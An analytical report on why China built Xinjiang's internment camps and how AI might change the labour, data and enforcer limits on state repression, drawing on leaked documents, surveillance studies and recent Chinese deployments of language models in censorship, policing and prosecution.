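The deadliest attacks came well before the camps. Re-education remained small under Zhang Chunxian. By August 2014, officials in Turpan had identified 3,152 people as at risk and declared 3,087 of them transformed. Officials in Yining county identified 2,435. Leibold puts each group at about 1 per cent of the local Uyghurs, and most of them received individual sessions outside the farming season. In September 2015 attackers in Aksu killed fifty Han miners, but this did not lead to mass internment either.

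On 14 February 2017, three Uyghurs with knives killed five people near Hotan. The regional justice department then ordered "concentrated transformation" centres throughout the south, and Chen attended a national security meeting in Beijing. Leibold thinks Xi probably approved the plan at that meeting, but the details are secret. Five deaths cannot explain a response so much greater than the one that had followed fifty deaths, so the attack looks more like the occasion for the crackdown than its cause. Oddly, Beijing claims that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016, which leaves this one out.

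Greitens and her colleagues can reply that the foreign threat grew in between, but the critique found a flaw in the evidence they gave for this in a follow-up article for the Brookings Institution. To show that the leadership had noticed the contacts and threats of 2014 to 2016, they quoted Xi's warning about fighters trained in Syria and Afghanistan. Xi gave that warning in the spring of 2014, before the events he was supposedly responding to. His speeches prove that he feared foreign-trained attackers, but not that he feared them more by 2017. A bomber did attack the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan on 30 August 2016, but Beijing had already chosen Chen, who gave his first speech in Urumqi that day.

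Assimilation explains the timing no better, by the critique's own account, because the aim dates back at least to the 2014 conference. Chen's arrival fits the date best and explains the methods well, but it is a poor explanation of why the crackdown happened. Beijing appointed him, perhaps because it had already decided on harsher methods, and he had not built a camp network of this size in Tibet. The camps also closed while he was still in charge, and the boarding schools and labour transfers continued after he left in December 2021.

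Part of the delay may have been preparation. In February 2014 Zhang announced that 200,000 officials would go to live in the villages over the next three years, and those three years ended just as the camps began to fill. The timing may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the party-state had the motive in 2014 but lacked the means, which would be a reason to doubt that its behaviour will stay the same as its technology improves.

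### Why Kazakhs and people with relatives abroad

Kazakhs had no part in the attacks that Beijing cites, so an explanation based on Uyghur militants does not easily account for their detention. A broad fear of foreign influence would explain it, because many Kazakhs have family in Kazakhstan. Assimilation explains it more easily, because Kazakhs are another Muslim people with their own language. Quotas may also have contributed. If northern counties had quotas and few Uyghurs to detain, officials could have met them only by detaining Kazakhs, though nobody has published a quota for a Kazakh county.

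The focus on relatives abroad is the best evidence for Greitens, Lee and Yazici's view that officials feared transnational networks. That fear would give officials a reason to pick a woman with a sister overseas, whereas a wish to assimilate Uyghurs would not, since she is no more Uyghur than her neighbour. But the pattern is probably weaker than it looks. The main cases on the Karakax List all had relatives abroad because officials selected them on that basis, and the families who speak to journalists are mostly those with someone outside China. The IJOP's flags for foreign calls are better evidence, since they show what the police were searching for. But phone records are also easy to search, and an official who needed names would have found them there regardless of the danger.

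### Why officials flagged harmless habits

Leibold cites lists of suspicious signs that included giving up alcohol or cigarettes, wearing a headscarf, criticising bilingual education, and buying dumbbells or boxing gloves for no apparent reason. Each explanation can account for some of them. Giving up alcohol or cigarettes and wearing a headscarf mark a person as a practising Muslim, so a government that wanted to weaken Islam would look for them. Dumbbells have nothing to do with Uyghur culture, but police might suspect that the buyer was training to fight.

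The preventive theory covers the whole list because it treats any sign of changed thinking as an early symptom. But it predicts almost nothing, since hardly any habit falls outside it. Officials' estimates suggest how the theory worked in practice. In 2015 Zhang Yun, the Party secretary of the regional justice department, said that 30 per cent of people in southern villages were infected with extremism, and early the next year an Urumqi sociologist put the share at 20 per cent. One adult in eight is a smaller share than either estimate, so detaining that many would have seemed restrained to someone who believed those figures.

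It is hard to tell from such beliefs whether security or assimilation came first. Melbourne Asia Review's *Social reengineering in the name of security* argues that the Party thinks it can be secure only once it has replaced independent Turkic Muslim identities with ones that fit Han norms. If so, the two motives are largely the same, because officials who sincerely feared terrorism would have attacked Uyghur culture, believing it to be the source.

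### Why pressure also rose in Inner Mongolia

In 2020, Inner Mongolia's government ordered schools to teach several subjects in Mandarin instead of Mongolian, although the region had no insurgency or terrorist attacks. Surveillance purchases there suggest that officials were worried about more than schooling. Counterterrorism doesn't explain these measures, and neither does Chen's leadership, since he never governed the region. Xi's national policy explains them well, because at its 2017 congress the Party added to its constitution the aim of forging a shared consciousness of the Chinese nation, which applies to all of China's minorities.

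The comparison is also evidence that assimilation does not fully explain the crackdown. Inner Mongolia had the same leader, the same policy on national identity and the same kind of officials, yet no mass camps. Something else must have turned assimilation into internment in Xinjiang, most likely fear of organised violence or separatism. Chen may have made the difference instead, and two regions are too few to separate his effect from that of fear. The case of Falun Gong suggests that the fear need not be of terrorism. The Party suppressed Falun Gong because it regarded a large, well-organised movement outside its control as a threat to its power.

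### How the causes fit together

The explanations are most plausible when combined. China's leaders wanted a single national identity and so saw Uyghur and Kazakh difference as a problem. Attacks and foreign links made the problem look urgent, and Xi demanded severity. Chen responded by building a system of camps, and frightened officials may have detained more people than anyone had planned. The evidence is strongest for the pressure on officials, because the orders and punishments are in writing, and weakest for Xi's intentions before 2017.

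Beijing may not have planned so many detentions, but it knew about them and let them continue, so bureaucratic accident doesn't fully explain their scale. Zhao complained of overcrowding in the June 2018 speech that also described Xi's support, and many people stayed in the camps for another year.

Different motives seem to govern different parts of the policy. New imprisonment fell sharply after 2019, once open resistance had ended, which fits the security explanation. Meanwhile, Mandarin boarding schools expanded and the Ethnic Unity Law extended the policy to the whole country, which fits the assimilation explanation. Forecasters often assume a single motive, so they expect a secure government either to relax, if they believe in the terrorist threat, or to press on, if they believe in a plan to destroy the Uyghurs. Neither forecast fits this record well. AI that made the rulers secure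 could reduce one kind of repression and leave another untouched.

| Cause | Prediction for Uyghurs and other minorities if AI made the rulers secure | Prediction for the Han majority |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of violence and separatism | Fewer detentions, because police could pick out real plotters; the watching itself continues | Little change, except for groups that organise outside the Party |
| Assimilation | Pressure on language, religion and family life continues, and may grow once resistance carries no risk | Little direct effect, except on believers such as Falun Gong practitioners |
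| Leaders' choices | Policy follows the ruler's wishes and could ease or harden when the ruler changes | The same, with fewer people able to object |
| Bureaucratic incentives | Fewer arbitrary detentions if superiors reward accuracy; more if they keep quotas and AI supplies the names | Over-enforcement in any national campaign with strict targets, as under zero-Covid |

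## Working out which limits on repression AI would remove

Whether AI would make China's rulers secure depends on what limits them now. Watching people takes a lot of labour, police databases have gaps, some officials disobey orders, and frightened people hide what they think. AI would ease some of these problems far more than others. Even if it solved all of them, the party-state might coerce either more people or fewer.

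### How many officials it would take

In 2014, Xinjiang's regional leadership planned to post 200,000 officials to villages over three years, or one for every 65 of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. Applying the same ratio to China's 1.4 billion people would take about 21.5 million officials.

A later programme, "Becoming Family", required far more officials. According to Human Rights Watch, 1.1 million stayed with Muslim families to monitor and indoctrinate them. That is about one official for every 12 people. At the same ratio, China as a whole would need nearly 120 million officials, more than the Communist Party's membership of roughly 100 million.

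China's existing forces are much smaller. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the uniformed police at about 2 million and the main domestic security agency at about 100,000. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed 0.6 per cent of the population full-time. Grid management would need up to 1.4 million people at full strength, according to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*.

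| Staffing level | People per official | Officials needed for 1.4 billion people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grid management at full strength | 1,000 | 1.4 million |
| Uniformed police today | 700 | 2 million |
| Stasi officers in East Germany | about 170 | 8.4 million |
| Officials sent to Xinjiang's villages from 2014 | 65 | 21.5 million |
| Officials in "Becoming Family" | 12 | 118 million |

Both Xinjiang figures overstate the work involved, because the officials took turns. If the 200,000 each served for a year, about 67,000 were in the villages at any time. Officials in "Becoming Family" typically stayed for about five days every two months, so the 1.1 million did the work of some 92,000 full-time staff. Scaled up to the whole country, these numbers come to 7 to 10 million full-time workers, not counting the police and the camp guards. That is close to the Stasi's ratio and around 1 per cent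 of China's workforce. A government that badly wanted that many watchers could probably find them, at great expense.

AI could take over much of the desk work. Local officials in Xinjiang reported working from early morning until midnight, with hardly any holidays, to keep the databases up to date. Software could transcribe phone calls, compare records and draft the reports. Human Rights in China describes a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, that is developing tools to estimate a person's "political risk" from internet, location and phone records before that person has done anything in public. Nobody has published the share of officials' time that went on paperwork. If it was half, and AI did all of it, the number of people needed nationally would fall to between 3.5 and 5 million.

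Using AI to choose whom to visit would reduce staffing much more. Suppose it could pick out the 5 per cent of the population that the authorities most wanted to watch, or 70 million people. At one official for every 65 of them, the authorities would need about 1.1 million officials, fewer than the planned number of grid staff. But this would only work for a government that is looking for particular people. In Xinjiang, officials stayed with ordinary families partly to change how they lived, and skipping 95 per cent of the homes would have defeated that purpose.

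Without capable robots, AI would not remove the need for people to do the physical work of repression, such as searching houses, putting petitioners on trains home and guarding camps. Detaining adults across China at Konasheher's rate of 12.5 per cent would mean about 140 million prisoners. Even with only one guard for every 20 prisoners, the authorities would need about 7 million guards.

The country would also lose the prisoners' labour. *'Absolutely No Mercy'* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) cites internal reports from Xinjiang of crops that nobody could plant or harvest because so many workers had gone. AI that replaced workers on a large scale would reduce this economic loss, but replacing farm workers, like replacing guards, would require robots.

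### Pei's case for informants and organisation

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks foreign accounts overstate the importance of the technology. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the backbone of Chinese surveillance. His book *The Sentinel State* draws on the yearbooks and gazetteers of local governments, which sometimes disclose how many people the authorities watch and how many help them do it.

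Pei estimates from these sources that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly without pay. The police also recruit their own informants. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on the two main watch lists. The Party's political-legal committees coordinate surveillance, and the police share the work with universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies, so the secret police can stay small.

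Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Doing that for everyone on the lists would take between 37 and 64 million watchers, so authorities can use the method on only a small number of targets at a time. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest.

Pei also thinks the technology is easy to evade. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) quotes him as saying that a mask or a hat can defeat a face-recognition camera and aluminium foil can hide a phone, but that people can't tell which of their colleagues is an informant. The cameras need constant cleaning because China is dusty. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money.

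Xi appears to value organisation as highly as Pei does. In secret speeches in 2014, he called for new technology in Xinjiang but also for neighbourhood informants, and said of Communists, "We're the best at organizing for a task".

*Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024) provides statistical support for Pei's view. Zhaowen Guo found that cameras and human agents, the men and women in red armbands who patrol Chinese neighbourhoods, were both associated with fewer protests, but only having more agents made a complaint less likely to escalate into unrest. An agent who knows the residents can promise to deal with one person's problem and warn another to keep quiet. Guo also interviewed agents. Many start each month with 10 points, losing one for failing to visit a key person and between two and five for letting a complaint grow into collective action, and their pay falls with their points.

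Pei's evidence has an important bias, because yearbooks record staff and informants much better than software. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works because the details are classified. His examples of evasion also concern one device at a time, and the Beijing protester who covered his face in 2022 still got a call from the police.

Informants and AI may also work better together than either does alone. Pei found that only about 3 per cent of what general informants report concerns people such as dissidents and Falun Gong practitioners. The rest is about what is going on in society, and Pei says of grid management that aggregating such information is "really tough". Language models are good at sorting millions of dull reports, so AI could make an existing network of informants much more useful. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng,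 Demes and Chen, describes surveillance under Xi as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations, which would mean that people and machines are only partly alternatives.

Pei's argument is harder to answer outside China. Foreign governments can buy Chinese equipment but, as he puts it, "they cannot import the CCP", with its cells in villages and factories and its control over people's careers. Beijing has the same difficulty when it tries to watch people abroad, because AI could read their messages but could not supply officials to visit their homes.

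### Unconnected databases and faked reports

Police data in China are often poor. Human Rights Watch quotes a researcher working for the police who complained that big data involved "so much more speculation than actual application". Basic records were incomplete, and different companies had built systems that could not exchange information.

AI could remove some of the obstacles to combining surveillance data. It can match two records of the same person when the spellings differ, read handwriting and convert one company's format into another's. It cannot make a department hand over data it would rather keep, though in Xinjiang orders from the regional leadership were enough to do that.

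The people carrying out surveillance may also file false reports. A woman from Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that the people guarding her under house arrest photographed her doing various things around the house and then went home. They later sent the pictures to their superiors one at a time, pretending to have taken them on different days. A database of such pictures would show her being closely watched on days when nobody was watching her.

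Chinese cities now use technology to catch this kind of cheating. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, who calls this system a "two-layer panopticon" because the government watches citizens in one layer and its own front-line workers in the other. Grid workers must carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang's team collected 51,611 procurement contracts and found that protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally.

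The finding is plausible, but cities that buy such systems may also be tightening control in other ways, and contracts do not show how supervisors use the equipment. Live photographs would have stopped the woman's guards from going home, but they would not have stopped officials from treating checks on missing villagers as a formality, as they were doing by 2019. Those officials did make the visits, so a tracker would have recorded that they were doing their job. AI that listened to the conversations could catch them too, though it would also make officials afraid to use any judgement.

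### Wang Yongzhi and the loyalty of enforcers

Anthropic and Amodei both argue that AI would remove a check on tyranny. This argument depends on human enforcers sometimes refusing orders. The best-known example in Xinjiang is Wang Yongzhi, who became Party secretary of Yarkand county in January 2015.

At first, Wang did what his superiors wanted. The Conversation's *Leaked documents on Uighur detention camps in China* reports that, according to his confession, he built two large detention facilities, one as big as 50 basketball courts, and doubled spending on things like checkpoints and surveillance. Quartz's *China sees online tributes to official who freed Uyghurs in Xinjiang* reports that he later released more than 7,000 of the county's 20,000 detainees.

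Wang's reasons are uncertain. According to the confession, which NDTV quotes, he feared that detaining so many people would "knowingly fan conflict and deepen resentment". He also had to meet economic targets if he wanted promotion, and The Conversation concludes that he acted from self-interest, not principle. But The China Project's *Xi Jinping on Xinjiang in leaked documents* (2019) says the confession was probably coerced. The Party circulated it to other officials as a warning, so it had good reason to make Wang look selfish.

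The public heard mostly about corruption. According to *Xinjiang official removed, expelled* (Cao, 2018), the official statement accused Wang of taking and paying bribes, forming cliques and hiding property. It also said he had gone against the central leadership's plan for Xinjiang, but Cao's report does not mention any released detainees.

In 2017, the authorities opened about 12,000 investigations into Party members in Xinjiang for violations in the "fight against separatism and extremism", though nobody knows how many of these concerned leniency. In Yarkand, a justice department employee told Radio Free Asia that about 300 officials and police had later been judged "two-faced" because they were kind to people blamed for an incident there ten years before. One of them is serving 20 years, according to Radio Free Asia's *Former Uyghur official confirmed serving jail sentence for ‘two-faced’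 actions*.

Wang's case only partly supports the argument about enforcers. His decision freed 7,000 people, at least for a time, and a system that carried out orders automatically would have freed none of them. But he had filled the camps first, and the party-state replaced him and carried on. Zenz's small sample of Yarkand villages had a higher share of adults in custody than Konasheher, so it gives no sign that Wang's releases reduced repression in the county for long. Nobody has established how many of the 7,000 the police detained again.

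A lone official who refuses orders is a weak restraint because the Party can punish and replace him. It is much more dangerous to a government when many enforcers refuse at once, such as soldiers who will not fire on a crowd, and nothing in Xinjiang tested that. Most of the people in the camps belonged to minorities whom many Han distrusted, so Han officials and police had less reason to refuse than they would have had if the prisoners had been their own neighbours.

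AI could weaken the restraint by watching enforcers or by replacing them, though replacing them in physical work requires robots. A system that recorded every release would have exposed Wang quickly. An ordinary rule, such as the November 2017 requirement that the prefecture approve every release, would have done the same.

Human staff also restrain a government by revealing what it does. A member of the Chinese political establishment leaked the Xinjiang Papers to The New York Times, hoping to prevent Xi and other leaders from escaping blame. After the Times published its report, a few users of the Chinese social media platform Weibo got past the censors with a line from the internal case against Wang: "He refused to round up everyone who should be rounded up." A campaign with a smaller staff would have fewer people who could leak its documents, and AI that monitored the remaining staff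 would make leaking more dangerous.

### What frightened people reveal

A dictator has trouble finding out what people think, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make this worse. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes its claim that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

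People under a dictatorship praise the government and avoid dangerous subjects, so a model trained on what they write and do makes them appear content. Officials base policy on that result, and people adjust to what officials seem to want, which makes the next round of data look even better. A ruler who has silenced complaints may never learn that the model is wrong. Democracies have biased data too, but a group that an algorithm treats unfairly can expose the error by protesting or going to court.

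One reply is that the police don't depend on stated opinions. A person can praise Xi online every day, but will find it much harder to hide for years whom they call, where they travel and who visits them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the same information problem and concludes that digital surveillance helps solve it by revealing which individuals strongly oppose the government. Xu concedes that repression may teach people to hide their views even better, but thinks a government can limit this by hiding most of its repression.

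The two arguments are compatible, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A government may be able to find the organiser of a protest without realising that millions of people share the organiser's anger. After the blank-paper protests of 2022, for example, the police traced many participants within days, but Pei says the protests took Beijing by surprise. He attributes part of the delay in the response to the protests spreading on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and Shanghai had to wait for instructions from the capital. AI might have alerted officials sooner, but it would not have shortened the wait for instructions unless somebody had given it, or the local police, the authority to act.

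Xinjiang's records would make especially bad training data. The IJOP seems to have relied mostly on if-then rules written by people, but a newer model could learn from past cases. If it were trained on the detentions of 2017, it would learn whom officials had sent to the camps and treat every detention as correct, including those made to fill a quota. Later events could not correct the model, because detainees have no chance to show that they would have done nothing if left free.

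Errors like these may weaken a dictatorship in the long run, but they do little for its victims in the meantime. Uyghurs, for example, gained nothing from the poor quality of the evidence against them. Farrell and his co-authors recognize the danger to victims, writing in their subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous".

### Studies of surveillance and repression

Several researchers have compared Chinese localities to measure the effects of surveillance. Xu's study covers nearly all of China's counties and compares those that had completed parts of the Golden Shield with those that had not yet.

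The first comparison uses budgets from 1994 to 2007. The Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for finishing the first phase well. Xu treats the counties in those prefectures as having a complete system after 2005, and the counties in the other 280 or so prefectures as not having one. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts then grew more in the counties with the system. The estimated difference is 11.6 per cent when Xu compares changes over time in the two groups, and 3.6 per cent when Xu adjusts for the previous year's spending. Xu regards these as upper and lower limits on the effect.

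The second comparison uses 660 counties that piloted street cameras in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners from a database kept by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. The average county had 0.13 new prisoners a year, and about 0.1 more after the cameras were introduced, which Xu describes as nearly double. That is about one more known prisoner per county every ten years. The result held when Xu left out Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing.

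Xu also found that welfare spending rose less in counties with the system. The theory is that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep everyone reasonably satisfied, while one that can identify them can arrest them and spend less on benefits. Counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than would be expected from comparison with counties without it.

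The study has several weaknesses. Award-winning prefectures may have had ambitious police chiefs who would have obtained bigger budgets anyway, although spending in winning and other prefectures had followed similar trends beforehand. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, so they are an imprecise measure of repression. The prisoner database has only 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017, so it misses nearly all of the mass detention in Xinjiang. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because the remaining ones had learned to hide. Most of the technology in these years consisted of databases and cameras, with little AI.

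In "AI-tocracy" (final version 2023), Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with 28,023 contracts that security agencies had signed with face-recognition companies. Simply comparing places with and without AI would be misleading, because local governments buy more of it after unrest. A city might have both a lot of AI and many protests because the protests led it to buy the AI.

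They got round this by using weather conditions such as rain and thunder, which affect how likely protests are but which police purchases can't influence. Weather that favours unrest produced fewer protests in places that had already bought more police AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger (a common measure of how far places differ from the average) cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where governments had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least a half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result probably isn't explained by some cities being better run in general.

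In the same study, police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. Face recognition therefore seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for analysts. Language models could now take over part of that analysis.

This evidence also calls for caution, because the amount of AI a city owns, unlike the weather, is not close to random. In the main specification, the quarter reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard by which chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in ten. The unrest data come from news reports, which censorship may distort. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These were almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the place where the evidence would matter most, so the analysis is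 least informative there. Beraja and his co-authors do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented in August 2026, reaches similar results with different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and linked their locations to 136,330 protests. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to the total number of protests in a city. In the most heavily watched spots, cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres, though some protesters may have moved a little further away. The city-level result is a correlation, but "AI-tocracy" also found that cameras had little effect on unrest without software to identify the people they filmed.

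The effect of being watched may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate themselves and observe one another, but that they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. If so, a government that relied on cameras would have to punish people occasionally to keep the threat credible.

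### Whether precise targeting replaces mass detention

None of these studies measures total coercion. Fewer protests could mean that the police arrested a few organisers early or frightened a whole city. This matters because there are two opposite predictions about how better surveillance affects repression.

According to the substitution argument, a government that can identify its real opponents does not need to detain everyone who resembles them. Mass repression is expensive, damages the economy and creates new enemies. Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, whose work Xu cites, compared communist Bulgaria with Iraq under the Ba'ath Party. In Bulgaria, targeted repression replaced mass repression because the security service had collected more detailed information about individuals.

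Some of Xinjiang's history is consistent with this. The search of Zapya users cleared 98 per cent of them, whereas a village official with no database might have suspected them all. New prosecutions also fell steeply after the camps closed, while surveillance stayed in place, though that may be because so many of the targets were already in prison.

The events of 2017 are much harder to reconcile with substitution. The police in Xinjiang had more data on the population and detained more people than ever before. A defender of the argument can reply that officials had plenty of data but analyzed it too crudely to tell plotters from other people, and that far better AI could do so. This is a fair reply if officials were looking for plotters. If they wanted to detain people for praying or teaching their children the Quran, better AI would find more of them.

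Xu's results don't support a mild version of substitution either. Surveillance in Chinese counties was followed by more political arrests and slower growth in welfare spending. Targeted repression took the place of benefits for the general population, which is a worse exchange for most citizens than the one in Bulgaria. Xu's theory is also about stable dictatorships that want to prevent mass protest, which was only one of the party-state's aims in Xinjiang.

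### Whether cheaper repression means more of it

The scale argument is that a government will repress more when repression costs less. If AI cuts the cost of watching one person from 100 yuan a day to one yuan, the police can watch a hundred times as many people on the same budget. Whether they do depends on how much they want to watch the additional people.

Xinjiang supports part of this argument. The IJOP's region-wide searches cost little extra per person, and they led officials to people whom the village teams would have missed. But the campaign as a whole was expensive. The party-state paid for camps, guards and more than a million visiting officials because its leaders thought the threat justified the expense. Cost evidently did not firmly limit what they would do to people they strongly distrusted, so cheaper tools might change less for Uyghurs than for people the authorities have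 not so far thought worth the expense.

For the Han majority, a more important protection is that close surveillance takes so much labour. Pei's figures imply that the authorities watch fewer than one person in a hundred this way, and he thinks twice as many would overwhelm them, mainly because they lack the staff. AI could raise that limit a lot for the work done at a desk.

Public opposition is unlikely to limit surveillance of the Han. Guo found high support for surveillance in a survey, and respondents who read a government message about using it to care for children and the elderly rated its expansion almost one point higher on a seven-point scale. Few of them thought it would affect people like themselves. The survey had too few respondents from regions such as Xinjiang to show what people there think. Respondents who disapproved may also not have dared to say so.

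The scale argument is weaker for detention, because a camp needs guards, food and buildings however good the software is. It is strongest for penalties that a computer can impose by itself. For example, the Zhengzhou officials who turned bank depositors' health codes red could have added another thousand names with almost no extra work.

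## Checking how Chinese authorities use AI now

Most statistical studies of Chinese surveillance cover cameras, databases and face recognition. Since 2023, Chinese censors, police, prosecutors and prisons have also started using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. How they use these models is a useful check on forecasts based on evidence from 2017, because it shows which work officials give to AI first and whom they use it against. The common error is to count a press release, a tender or a question typed into a chatbot as a deployment, when a working system may be years away or may never follow.

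The widest survey is *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They combined tests of Chinese models with procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and official social media posts. They looked for areas where AI use or its risks had grown quickly between 2023 and 2025, so their examples probably show more advanced use than is typical across the Chinese state. They also warn that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the abilities the report describes in policing, courts and prisons may be marketing or propaganda.

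### Censorship by software and by hand

The evidence of actual use is best for censorship. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that it spans the public and private domains. Chinese law makes online platforms police their own users, which has created a market for censorship tools. Baidu sells a system that screens text, images, audio and live video, then passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Tencent's system can also check group chats and announcements in workplace software. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the censoring and can delete banned material within seconds.

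The companies still need human censors. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, employers wanted reviewers with "political acumen" who could recognise satire and coded speech. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about 420 to 840 dollars), which is low for office work. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can improve it. More than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting or supplying censors in 2025. This fits Minxin Pei's view that Chinese surveillance depends on labour, though job advertisements can't show whether the number of censors is rising or falling.

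Chinese chatbots are censored too, under detailed government requirements. Under a national standard issued in 2025, developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

Ryan and colleagues showed four Chinese and two American models 200 images, chosen because they were likely to trigger censorship, and asked about each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. For a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, the English description from Baidu's model, Ernie, mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the movement, while the simplified Chinese description called Falun Gong a danger to public safety and urged the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults".

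Some of the censorship came from the company hosting the model. GLM showed signs of refusing sensitive images when the researchers reached it through its developer, Z.ai, but not through another host. Alibaba's Qwen was still censored on an American host. The tests are good evidence of what these models will tell people, but they did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinions.

### Police, prosecutors and prisons

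In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Hangzhou announced that it had added R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Announcements this quick are evidence that officials wanted to appear up to date, but the new systems are unlikely to have already changed how the police worked. Ryan and colleagues also judge that language models and similar AI are at a fairly early stage in these systems.

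In a 2023 tender, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai, asked for software that would detect illegally parked cars and street vendors, and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Baidu won the contract. The tender doesn't specify what sort of crowd would set off the alarm, so the town could use it to prevent a crush at a festival or to break up a protest.

The evidence is stronger for prosecutors in Shanghai. Since 2019 the city has had the 206 System, which was built by the company iFlyTek and combines case data from the police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021. They found that decisions on arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables. These included the severity of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had admitted guilt, but also the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system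 had recommended without fully disclosing its data, methods or accuracy.

Shanghai's prosecutors have since trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and added DeepSeek in March 2025. The new system also looks for "deviations" by prosecutors. If it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must give reasons and fill in an approval form for a senior official.

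In both examples, the human is more lenient than the software. Such checks are an early, mild example of using AI to monitor enforcers. They could expose a prosecutor who had taken a bribe, but they also make it more trouble for officials to be lenient than to be severe.

It is unclear how many courts and prosecutors' offices work this way. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlyTek's language model. Those 28 are less than 1 per cent of China's around 3,500 courts, although other companies supply courts too. Courts in other countries also use AI. Brazilian courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, and Malaysia has software that recommends sentences. But in China, where courts answer to the Party, a defendant has little chance of getting anyone to question the software.

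Many other claims about Chinese criminal justice rest on a single announcement or advertisement. The examples below, all from Ryan and colleagues, are at very different stages.

| Practice | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores how dangerous a prisoner is and how hard to reform | A vendor's advertisement | On sale, with no buyer named |
| Drone patrols at Pukou Prison in Jiangsu | A procurement announcement from 2024 | Bought |
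| More than 100 "smart prisons" | A state media article from 2023 | Installed, by the official account |
| DeepSeek used to build profiles of prisoners in Fujian and predict their progress | A statement by the provincial prison administration | Use claimed |
| Prosecutors in Anhui reviewing cases 50 to 70 per cent faster | Reports on the system's launch | Effect claimed |

At most two or three of the five are deployments. Even where a system is in use, it may not do what its makers promise. A prison in Guangzhou introduced face recognition at roll-call that flags prisoners who seem angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. Many psychologists doubt that a face reliably shows what someone feels, and a prisoner whom the software misreads has no way to object.

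### Models for Uyghur and Tibetan

Chinese companies have little commercial reason to build good language models for minority languages. China's Uyghurs number about 12 million, less than 1 per cent of the population. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur poorly, and some platforms therefore advertise for human reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan.

The state is funding language models that the market does not supply. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean and use them to analyse public opinion. The laboratory's stated goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, judge the mood of posts and give early warnings. Ryan and colleagues write that the government is already testing some systems of this type, but the laboratory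 describes the full platform as something it will eventually build.

The laboratory also wants to analyse posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. A model that could process all their public posts would make it easier to identify activists and pressure their relatives in Xinjiang.

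Ryan and colleagues sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. They write that a satellite with AI on board, developed in 2018, enables "systematic continuous regional surveillance" of Xinjiang because it circles the Earth about 15 times a day. But they also say that a satellite in this kind of orbit passes over a given place at roughly the same time each day, so it cannot watch any place continuously. The only use they document is monitoring road traffic.

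### Requests to ChatGPT

American AI companies have a different kind of evidence, because they can see what users ask their models to do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts the company banned because they seemed to belong to people linked to Chinese government bodies. One user asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related were travelling.

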